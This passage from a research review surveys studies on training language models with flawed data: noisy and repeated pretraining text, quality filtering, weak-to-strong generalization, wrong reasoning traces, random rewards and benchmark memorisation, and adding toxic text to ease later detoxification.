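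Part of the problem is that developers train these classifiers to copy a language model's ratings. On 100 pages chosen because rewriting had changed their scores the most, human raters' scores were 0.77 points lower than the language model's, on a scale from 0 to 5. The study didn't test false pages, but a classifier that rewards style is a poor defence against well-written falsehoods.

Researchers had already questioned strict classifiers. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) noted that the makers of GPT-3 had used one to discard about 98.7% of their web data. He found that aggressive filtering can make a model worse, and suspected that a quality score becomes less reliable the harder a developer selects for it.

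Classifiers can still raise benchmark scores. Nait Saada and colleagues used one to select the top 20% of a web collection, then treated that selection as the trusted collection for a second classifier. A model trained on the second classifier's top 1% answered 53.8% of test questions correctly, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the first selection. But when they ranked text by classifier score instead of the amount of shuffling, training on higher-ranked text did not consistently improve predictions on lower-ranked text. They conclude that the score mainly reflects style and subject.

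### Unstable training and repeated pages

A model large enough to set junk aside may still fail to train properly. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted random tokens between the ordinary tokens of each document and counted how often the loss shot up and stayed high. This never happened in their runs on clean text. It happened most often when the noise was drawn from only five different tokens, and less often when it was drawn from the whole vocabulary, as it was in Ru and colleagues' main experiments.

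Larger models failed more often, especially if they had many layers. With 5% noise, a model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters failed in 15% of runs. Mohri and colleagues found the opposite trend, but in their data the junk came in separate documents. The models that failed lacked a common safeguard that keeps the values inside attention layers from growing too large. The result is a warning for developers of deep models, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary web junk causes such failures.

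Repeated pages do more damage than their lack of new information would suggest. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models on educational web pages. Pages that appeared once made up 90% of the tokens, and a smaller set of pages that appeared many times made up the other 10%. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times. Its loss matched that of a model trained without repeats on 67% of the compute. For a model with 34 million parameters, the equivalent figure in the worst case was 81%.

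All of Common Crawl probably contains a much larger share of duplicates than a 670-million-token sample. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge this but don't expect it to change their conclusions. However, repetition has been found to harm larger models more, which is a reason for doubt because the paper's case for raw text depends on very large models.

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, tried to make models more tolerant of junk before pretraining. They first trained each model briefly on sequences generated by 1,000 small neural networks with random weights. These sequences look like noise but contain long-range patterns. After 65 million tokens of this, a one-billion-parameter model needed 49% less text than an unprepared one to reach the same final loss in pretraining with 15% noise. During that pretraining,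 the prepared models relied less and less on corrupted tokens when processing other corrupted tokens, while ordinary models relied on them increasingly.

Some of this benefit doesn't depend on noise, since in smaller models the preparation lowered the loss by 0.026 on clean data, compared with 0.052 with 50% noise. The billion-parameter models trained on only about 1.6 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the usual amount for their size, so part of the gain may be a head start that longer training would erase. Guo and colleagues present the method as an addition to filtering rather than a replacement.

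### Filtering on a limited budget

Filtering clearly helps when a developer can train on only part of the available text. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) found that filtering with simple quality rules improved a 1.2-billion-parameter model throughout its training. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did better on eight common benchmarks than models trained on randomly chosen web text.

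The advantage of filtering can disappear as training gets longer. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed this for models that match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and used a popular filter that kept the best 10%. When training covered 128 million examples, counting repeats, filtering raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered data was better. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times and had little left to learn from it.

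Language models can also learn a lot from repeated text if developers adjust the training. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared ten passes through DCLM-Baseline with one pass through RefinedWeb, which is ten times as large. The smaller dataset gave better results on 22 tasks, but only after they strengthened weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small and limits memorisation. In their largest test, with 12.6 billion parameters and 252 billion tokens, stronger weight decay raised the score for ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523.

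This result is compatible with the one for raw text, because the two studies trained for different lengths of time. Fang and colleagues gave both datasets the same amount of training, while Mohri and colleagues trained on each dataset until more training stopped helping or they ran out of compute. Fang and colleagues say that the looser dataset would probably do better if data were much scarcer than compute. The public version of DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, which would take more than five passes through that dataset.

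Mohri and colleagues repeated their comparison of raw text with RefinedWeb on larger samples to estimate when raw text would give better results for the whole of Common Crawl. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens before raw text gave better results, three passes at 2 billion tokens and ten at 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. An 80-million-parameter model had done better with raw text in the smallest sample, but never did in the largest.

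The paper extends these trends to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the data. Both methods put the crossing point near $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. The paper estimates current frontier pretraining at about $5 \times 10^{26}$, 2,000 times less, and cites a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030.

The two methods agree well, but they rest on the same small experiments, and the full crawl is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample. The projection also covers only RefinedWeb, so a better filter could push the crossing point further away. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the projected model, trained with $10^{30}$ operations over four passes through the crawl, would have roughly 170 trillion parameters.

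## Models that outperform flawed teachers and rewards

In most of the experiments so far, models learned from a mix of good and bad data. In others, models had only flawed sources to learn from, such as games between weak chess players, labels from a worse model, or random rewards. Some of these models still outperformed their teachers. The reasons differ, and in some cases the models learned very little from the flawed data.

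### Chess players with different weaknesses

A model that imitates many weak players can beat all of them if the players make different mistakes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines "transcendence" as a model performing better on average than the best of the experts who produced its data.

Suppose we have records of the moves three players chose in the same four chess positions. In each of the first three positions, one player blunders. In the fourth, two players fall into the same trap.

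| Position | Player A | Player B | Player C | Model that samples moves in proportion | Model that picks the most probable move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right 2/3 of the time | Right |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right 2/3 of the time | Right |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right 2/3 of the time | Right |
| 4 | Right | Trap | Trap | Right 1/3 of the time | Wrong |

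As with random label noise, a model that samples its answers reproduces the errors, while one that always picks the most probable answer avoids them. On the first three positions, the sampling model is right two times out of three, no better than the individual players, and the other model is right every time.

The sampling temperature $\tau$ sets how far a model leans towards its most probable choice. In the usual definition, the probability of move $x$ becomes

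$$p_\tau(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, odds of two to one become four to one, so the model finds the right move in the first three positions 80% of the time. A low temperature makes the majority move more likely even when it is wrong, so in position 4 the same change lowers the model's chance of finding the right move from 33% to 20%.

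To test this on real players, Zhang and colleagues took about a billion games from the chess site Lichess and trained models with 50 million parameters. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data listed the moves as text, without the board or the rules. The researchers then rated each model in 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three difficulty levels.

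At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. In the first model's games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by much more in a few positions. This would be expected if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders of their own.

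The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger players choose more similar moves, so there are fewer individual errors to average out. They found that moves varied less as the rating limit rose, but they could measure this only in common positions, mainly openings and endgames. They also note that averaging out errors is not evidence that a model can find ideas beyond those of human experts.

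*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) also states that a majority vote among experts works only when their errors are uncorrelated, and it describes another way for a model to outperform its teachers. If experts mostly produce data in their own specialities, a model trained on all of it can acquire more knowledge than any one expert has. Much of the web may fit this pattern, except on subjects where people repeating a popular mistake outnumber the specialists.

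### Weak labels for a strong student

A vote needs many teachers, but a capable model can also outperform a single one. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, errors included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

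$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same student model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that is no better than its teacher has a PGR of zero.

The students were base models from the GPT-4 family, and almost all of them beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% when the teacher was only slightly weaker and almost nothing when it was very weak. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how developers train assistants, where they usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

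Burns and colleagues attribute the successes to what the student learned in pretraining. A model trained on most of the web can probably distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, so even unreliable labels may be enough to indicate which distinction the researcher wants. They warn that this prior learning may make the experiment too easy. The student's pretraining data contained plenty of human-level work on these tasks, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work to train a future model on.

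### When students copy the errors

With unlimited weak labels and enough training, a student would imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw the start of this when the teacher was much weaker than the student. Students often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires the correct labels.

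The larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, even though they had more capacity to do so. The researchers also tried a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term made students copy fewer errors, but it did not help on every task.

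Later theoretical work supports the advice to stop training early. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed small image-recognition networks and showed that, with plenty of data, a student corrects wrong labels early in training but can lose this gain if training continues. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also recommends against long training on weak labels, and finds that the student's results depend heavily on how accurate and well calibrated the teacher is.

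Stopping early is not always necessary. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student that has the same capacity as its teacher and is trained until it fits every label. The student can still differ from its teacher because it has too few examples to reproduce the teacher exactly.

The kind of error matters more than its amount. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in a mathematical model of regression. A student can filter out errors that come from randomness in its teacher's training. But if the teacher lacks a relevant feature, its labels limit how well the student can do, because the student discards useful information to match them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) finds that a student is more likely to outperform its teacher when it approximates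 an average over possible teachers. This is similar to the explanation based on the chess players' vote.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that a student also gains less from a teacher that resembles it, presumably because the same errors are easy for similar models to learn. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies a best case in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. It also identifies conditions in which the student doesn't improve at all.

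These proofs concern networks far simpler than a language model, but they agree with the OpenAI results on the main point, that a student is likely to copy errors that are regular and easy to learn. Human supervisors make such errors when they consistently prefer longer or more flattering answers, for example.

### Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer. Developers who train on these traces usually discard those that end in a wrong answer, but Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues kept them in *Shape of Thought* (2025). For each problem, they sampled 64 solutions from a 27-billion-parameter Google model, then fine-tuned smaller models on either the solutions with right answers or those with wrong ones. They compared both kinds of training data with correct solutions written by people. The table gives the results for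 Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters.

| Test | Human solutions | Model solutions, right answers | Model solutions, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | none available | 36% | 16% |

Training on solutions with wrong answers worked better than training on correct human-written solutions in all three tests that allowed the comparison. GSM8K was the only test where it worked better than training on solutions with right answers, and each training set there had just 594 examples. Each figure is the best test score reached at any point in training, so small differences deserve little weight.

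One reason is that many "wrong" solutions were mostly right. Of ten that the researchers read, six had only minor problems. Of ten solutions with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. In one, the model counted the same course combinations several times and reached the correct total by luck.

Chandra and colleagues also argue that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. Before fine-tuning, Gemma's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.58 on the machine-written ones. Training on the human solutions gave a score of 17% on MATH-500, while training on the larger model's paraphrases of them, which kept the same content, gave 20%.

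However, familiar style does not make up for bad reasoning. The researchers asked the larger model for solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with solutions that had correct answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 18% when a quarter of the solutions were completely flawed, 14% when half were, 12% when three-quarters were and 8% when all were. The starting loss on the completely flawed set was 0.59, almost the same as on the good set.

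Filtering out wrong answers can also remove the hardest problems. *Hint Tuning* (2026) trained one model on 1,000 reasoning traces and another on the 421 of them that ended correctly. The first model scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and the second scored 43.3%. That is a difference of two problems out of 30, and the filtered set was less than half the size of the full one. The filter had also removed most of the long attempts at difficult problems, which is a reason to check what a correctness filter removes besides errors.

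Two studies of question answering appear to conflict over whether training on wrong reasoning traces helps. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) paired wrong reasoning with the right final answer, and on one dataset this gave the most accurate final answers. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), deliberately wrong traces were among the worst to train on, but correct traces generated from a template did about as badly, and traces written freely by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 usually did best. Both results suggest that the form of a trace can affect the final answer more than its truth does. The accuracy of the reasoning also matters, though, and on another dataset in the first study it was much lower in models trained on wrong traces.

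### Random rewards and a habit of writing code

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each question and a program gives each one a reward, normally 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if not. GRPO, the algorithm in the studies below, compares each reward $R_i$ with the others for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

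Training then makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with either correct or useless rewards. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong answer key raised it by 24.1 points, and deciding each reward by a coin flip raised it by 21.4 points.

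The same rewards mostly left models from the Llama and OLMo families unchanged or made them worse. Shao and colleagues trace the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code when solving problems. Before this training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9% of the solutions with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with any of the useless rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. On average across the rewards that changed the model's approach, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which it switched from words to code.

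Shao and colleagues attribute the bias towards code under random rewards to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability, typically to 20% of its starting value. Without clipping, the updates should cancel, because the average of $A_i$ is zero under random rewards. Once updates have moved a probability past the limit in either direction, clipping blocks further movement in that direction but still allows movement back. For a token that starts at 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which it can never exceed, so clipping only ever blocks decreases. Tokens that were already likely therefore tend to become more likely.

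When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement. Individual runs got better or worse by chance.

### Memorised tests

Random rewards may have brought out memorized test problems more than a habit of writing code. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero.

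Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised and repeated the training on them. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

Shao and colleagues' results on the AIME competition fit this explanation. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised the model's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the model's training data ended, the weak and useless rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Wu and colleagues found that when Qwen was given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete a fifth of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones.

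Some of the improvement may also reflect a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that, before reinforcement learning, Qwen did much better without the official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported scores that differed from those in official or standardised evaluations. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

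Memorisation does not settle why random rewards help, because *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports gains from them in Llama and QwQ models. Chen and colleagues calculate that clipping is too weak to act as a learning signal by itself. They argue that it makes a model's outputs less varied, which only sometimes helps. They too relied mainly on MATH-500, so a replication on new problems would be more convincing. Memorised answers probably explain a large part of Qwen's gain, but the cause of the rest is uncertain.

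### Rewards with real errors

Random errors in a reward shrink the gap between right and wrong answers, much as they did in the customs official's records. If the checking program accepts a share $\alpha$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\beta$ of right ones, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

$$(1-\beta) - \alpha$$

If both error rates are 20%, the difference is 0.6. A checker that flips a coin has a difference of zero, and one that makes more errors than that pushes the model towards wrong answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports experiments consistent with the view that noisy rewards mainly slow learning down if they still carry some information.

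Mistakes in an answer key do more harm than this formula suggests, because the model is penalised every time it gives the right answer to an affected question. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked the key of wrong answers from *Spurious Rewards* and found that at least 16% of them were right, often because a problem had several valid answers or because the checker did not recognise an equivalent form. After they removed these, a model trained entirely on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

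The damage grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. Several newer algorithms designed to cope with noise did not help. Some of them assume that errors occur independently of the question, which isn't true of a faulty answer key.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of ordinary human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the errors they found in 372 of them. Five models trained on the original version were 5 to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected one.

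They did not repeat the coin-flip experiment, so their results do not refute it. In their own random condition, they replaced each correct answer with a random number, so nearly every answer the model gave would have counted as wrong. The model finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score.

### Learning from the data or bringing out what was there

Judging how much a model learned from flawed data is easier when we know what it could do without that data. The chess models are the clearest case of a model learning from flawed data and surpassing it, because they started with random weights. Everything they knew about chess, including the rules, came from the games of weak players.

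The wrong reasoning traces are weaker evidence that a model can improve by training on flawed data. Gemma 2 2B solved 12% of MATH-500 without help and 17% with four worked examples in the prompt, so the 19% it reached after training on wrong answers was only two points higher than with the prompt. The model was still learning from the content, since training on completely flawed solutions lowered its score to 8%.

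The models in the OpenAI experiments learned even less from their weak labels. The largest models did about as well on many tasks with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning, which means they already had most of the ability. Five examples with weak labels worked less well than five with correct ones, so label quality still mattered.

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics. Shao and colleagues got 15.0 of the 21.4 points without any training, by making Qwen begin each solution with "Let's solve this using Python." In the 2026 revision of their abstract, they say that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in capability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens and found that the effect of training a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards depended sharply on whether the prompt still included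 an instruction to solve a maths problem.

Zhu and Kang gave models several attempts at each problem and found a related difference. Training on correct answers increased the number of problems a model could solve at least once. A model trained on wrong answers did better than the base model with a single attempt, but up to 6.1 points worse with several. It had become more consistent on some problems the base model could already solve, but no longer solved some others.

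Training can also bring out bad habits. One OLMo model in the study by Shao and colleagues wrote code in 98% of its solutions. It got 21.0% of those right, compared with 40.0% of the rest. Rewarding the model for wrong answers made it worse, but rewarding only wrong answers that contained no code raised its score by 5.5 points.

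## Toxic text in pretraining and easier detoxification

Removing toxic text from the training data makes a model less abusive, but it also has a drawback. Some researchers argue that developers who plan to correct a model's behaviour later should keep some toxic text, or even add more.

### The cost of removing toxic pages

Longpre and colleagues measured how filtering out toxic text affects a model's performance. They scored the pages of C4, a public collection of cleaned web text, for toxicity with Perspective API and removed those above a chosen threshold. They then pretrained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the remaining pages, fine-tuned it for each test and compared it with a model trained on all the pages. The mildest filter removed 2% of the text and hardly affected question answering. Each stricter filter lowered question-answering scores further, and the strictest removed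 39% of the text.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop may come from having less text. But they also tried the reverse, removing the 8% of the text with the lowest toxicity scores. The resulting model answered questions 1.7% better on average than the model trained on everything, and was the best of all the models at recognising toxicity. Having less text can't explain these improvements. Toxic pages in their data were longer than average and scored higher for quality than the least toxic ones, so the reverse filter may have removed mostly short, low-quality pages.

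A developer who cares only about the base model therefore has to choose between one that writes more insults and one that is worse at recognising them. Li and colleagues, at Harvard, argued that the choice changes when the developer also considers later correction. Earlier work had found that preference training bypasses a model's mechanism for producing toxic text rather than removing it. They reasoned that if the model will keep its concept of toxicity anyway, a clearer concept might be easier to suppress.

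### Superposition and entanglement

The idea of a clearer concept has a geometric meaning. Each layer of a language model turns text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent the text as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, so the further a point lies in the "toxicity" direction, the more toxic the text. This is called a linear representation. A simple classifier, called a probe, can detect such a concept, and steering can strengthen or weaken it by moving the point along that direction.

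A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a model needs many more concepts than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how small networks cope with the shortage. Their networks compressed a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tried to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

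ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how often the features occurred. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

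Elhage and colleagues call this packing of extra features superposition. Overlapping directions interfere, because one active feature looks like a slight activation of its neighbours. The interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together. For a version of the network without ReLU, the loss is roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

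where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum penalises the network for failing to store a feature, and the second penalises overlaps. Without ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions never pays. ReLU changes this because it can filter out small amounts of interference. As features became rarer, the less important ones began to overlap first, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions for longest.

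Those experiments varied the importance of features but not their frequency. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) let frequencies differ and found that common features tended to have stronger representations. Strongly represented features were close to right angles with one another, which left the weak ones with larger overlaps. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), the arrangement also depends on which words tend to occur together. As the network in that study grew, the representations of month names moved almost to right angles, while those of Roman numerals kept an ordered, overlapping pattern.

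Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other concept. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, scaled to length 1, then

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

A value of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means it lies on the same line as one of them. The measure uses the absolute value because opposite directions are entangled too. Moving the model away from one concept moves it towards the other.

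Entanglement matters for steering because pushing the activations by $c$ along $v_i$ also moves them by $c\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$ along $v_j$. If the toxicity direction had an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity would also push them 8 units away from informal speech.

Some overlap is unavoidable. With $N$ directions in $M$ dimensions, a result known as the Welch bound says that the largest overlap is at least

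$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.5, which they reach when evenly spaced. For 12 directions in four dimensions, it is 0.43.

### A toy test with Markov chains

To test whether rare concepts are more entangled, Li and colleagues generated sequences from three cyclic Markov chains, each of which loops through the same four symbols in a different way. For example, one chain might repeat A, B, C, D and another A, C, B, D, so a model has to work out which chain produced a sequence before it can predict the next symbol. With three chains and four symbols, the model has 12 chain-symbol combinations to represent. The researchers trained four-layer language models whose activations had only four dimensions, which forced the combinations to overlap.

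They made one chain rarer than the others and trained ten models at each level of rarity. The entanglement of the rare chain's features dropped sharply as the chain became more common, approaching the other chains' average of about 0.8. That average is well above the theoretical minimum of 0.43, so the models did not find the most even arrangement.

The experiment supports the idea that a concept gets a more distinct direction when the training data contains more examples of it. It doesn't show that the model then becomes easier to correct, because the researchers did not steer these toy models.

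### Adding 4chan to clean web text

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues used C4 as the clean text and 4chan posts as the toxic text. They trained models with the design of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models at each level from different random starting weights.

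Adding 4chan posts did little damage to general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.1% with 10% 4chan text and 32.8% with 20%. These scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and the differences between them are too small to show that 4chan text improves knowledge. Average accuracy on eight other benchmarks stayed at 51 or 52%.

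The researchers then looked for the concept of toxicity inside the models, using 8,960 statements from Toxigen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups with human toxicity ratings. They trained a probe on each attention head, a small unit that relates a token to earlier ones, to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. Average probe accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The 4chan model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which matters because steering uses the heads with the most accurate probes.

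An average gain of about one point is small, and the test compared the heads of two models, so it gives little indication of how much accuracy would vary between training runs. The paper's abstract also describes the representation of toxicity as less entangled, but for the Olmo models, Li and colleagues measured how well probes could detect toxicity, not how much its direction overlapped with other directions.

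### Results after correction

The researchers tried several ways of making the models less toxic. For steering, they selected the 30 best attention heads and shifted their activations away from toxicity at each step of generation, at three strengths. For prompting, they put an instruction to be respectful and unbiased before the text. For post-training, they tried supervised fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less so.

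Each model then continued 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations. Perspective API scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100. The loss on ordinary web text measures how much each correction damaged the model's ability to predict language.

| Correction | Toxigen, clean data | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean data | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
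|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
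| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model without correction, but less toxic after every correction. Prompting is informative because it doesn't use probes or directions. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the instruction to be respectful had almost no effect on the clean model but lowered the 4chan model's score by 21 points. This fits the idea that a model must have learned what toxicity is before it can follow an instruction to avoid it.

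Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose again beyond that, although it stayed below the level of the clean model. The models' ability to recognise toxicity kept improving up to 25%, so a clearer concept of toxicity can't be the only thing that determines how easy a model is to correct. At high shares, the stronger tendency to write toxic text may outweigh the benefit of a clearer concept. Li and colleagues recommend that developers find the best share by experiment, and say that 25% is far too much for practical use.

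### Comparing models at equal loss

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength favors the 4chan model, because strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. A fairer comparison matches the models on loss, and the table allows a rough one, made for this report. The 4chan model with medium steering had a loss of 2.85, and the clean model with strong steering had a loss of 2.88. At those settings, the 4chan model was still far less toxic on Toxigen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33).

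The remaining difference in loss may explain that small deficit. A straight line between the clean model's results for medium and strong steering gives a toxicity of about 14.7 at a loss of 2.85, which makes the two models practically level on this test. At a loss of 2.65, the same method gives the clean model scores of about 34.5 and 23.9, while the 4chan model with weak steering scored 16.25 and 20.09. The 4chan model therefore has an advantage on both tests when steering is weak, but only on Toxigen when it is stronger.

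One possible reason is that Li and colleagues trained their probes on Toxigen statements, so the steering directions may suit that test better. Toxigen covers hostility towards particular groups, which is also common on 4chan. If this is the reason, the benefit may be largest for the kind of toxicity that the added text contains.

The extra damage also complicates the explanation based on entanglement. Steering along a less entangled direction should have fewer side effects, yet the 4chan model's loss rose more at medium and strong settings. The same setting may have pushed that model further, since its toxicity also fell more. Medium steering lowered its Toxigen score by 41 points and raised its loss by 0.23, while strong steering lowered the clean model's score by 22 points and raised its loss by 0.28. In this comparison, steering removed more toxicity per unit of added loss in the 4chan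 model, though that model also had more toxicity to remove.

### Fine-tuning and preference training

Most developers change a model's behaviour through post-training rather than steering, so the last two rows of the table matter more for ordinary practice. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model was only 1.7 points less toxic than the clean one on Toxigen and 2.2 points less toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts, but after DPO the differences were 11.4 and 16.7 points.

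The DPO result also weakens the conclusion from the comparison at equal loss. On Real Toxicity Prompts, DPO brought the 4chan model's toxicity score to 13.02, lower than any correction achieved on the clean model. The best of those corrections, strong steering, scored 13.33 and had a higher loss (2.88, compared with 2.73 for the 4chan model with DPO).

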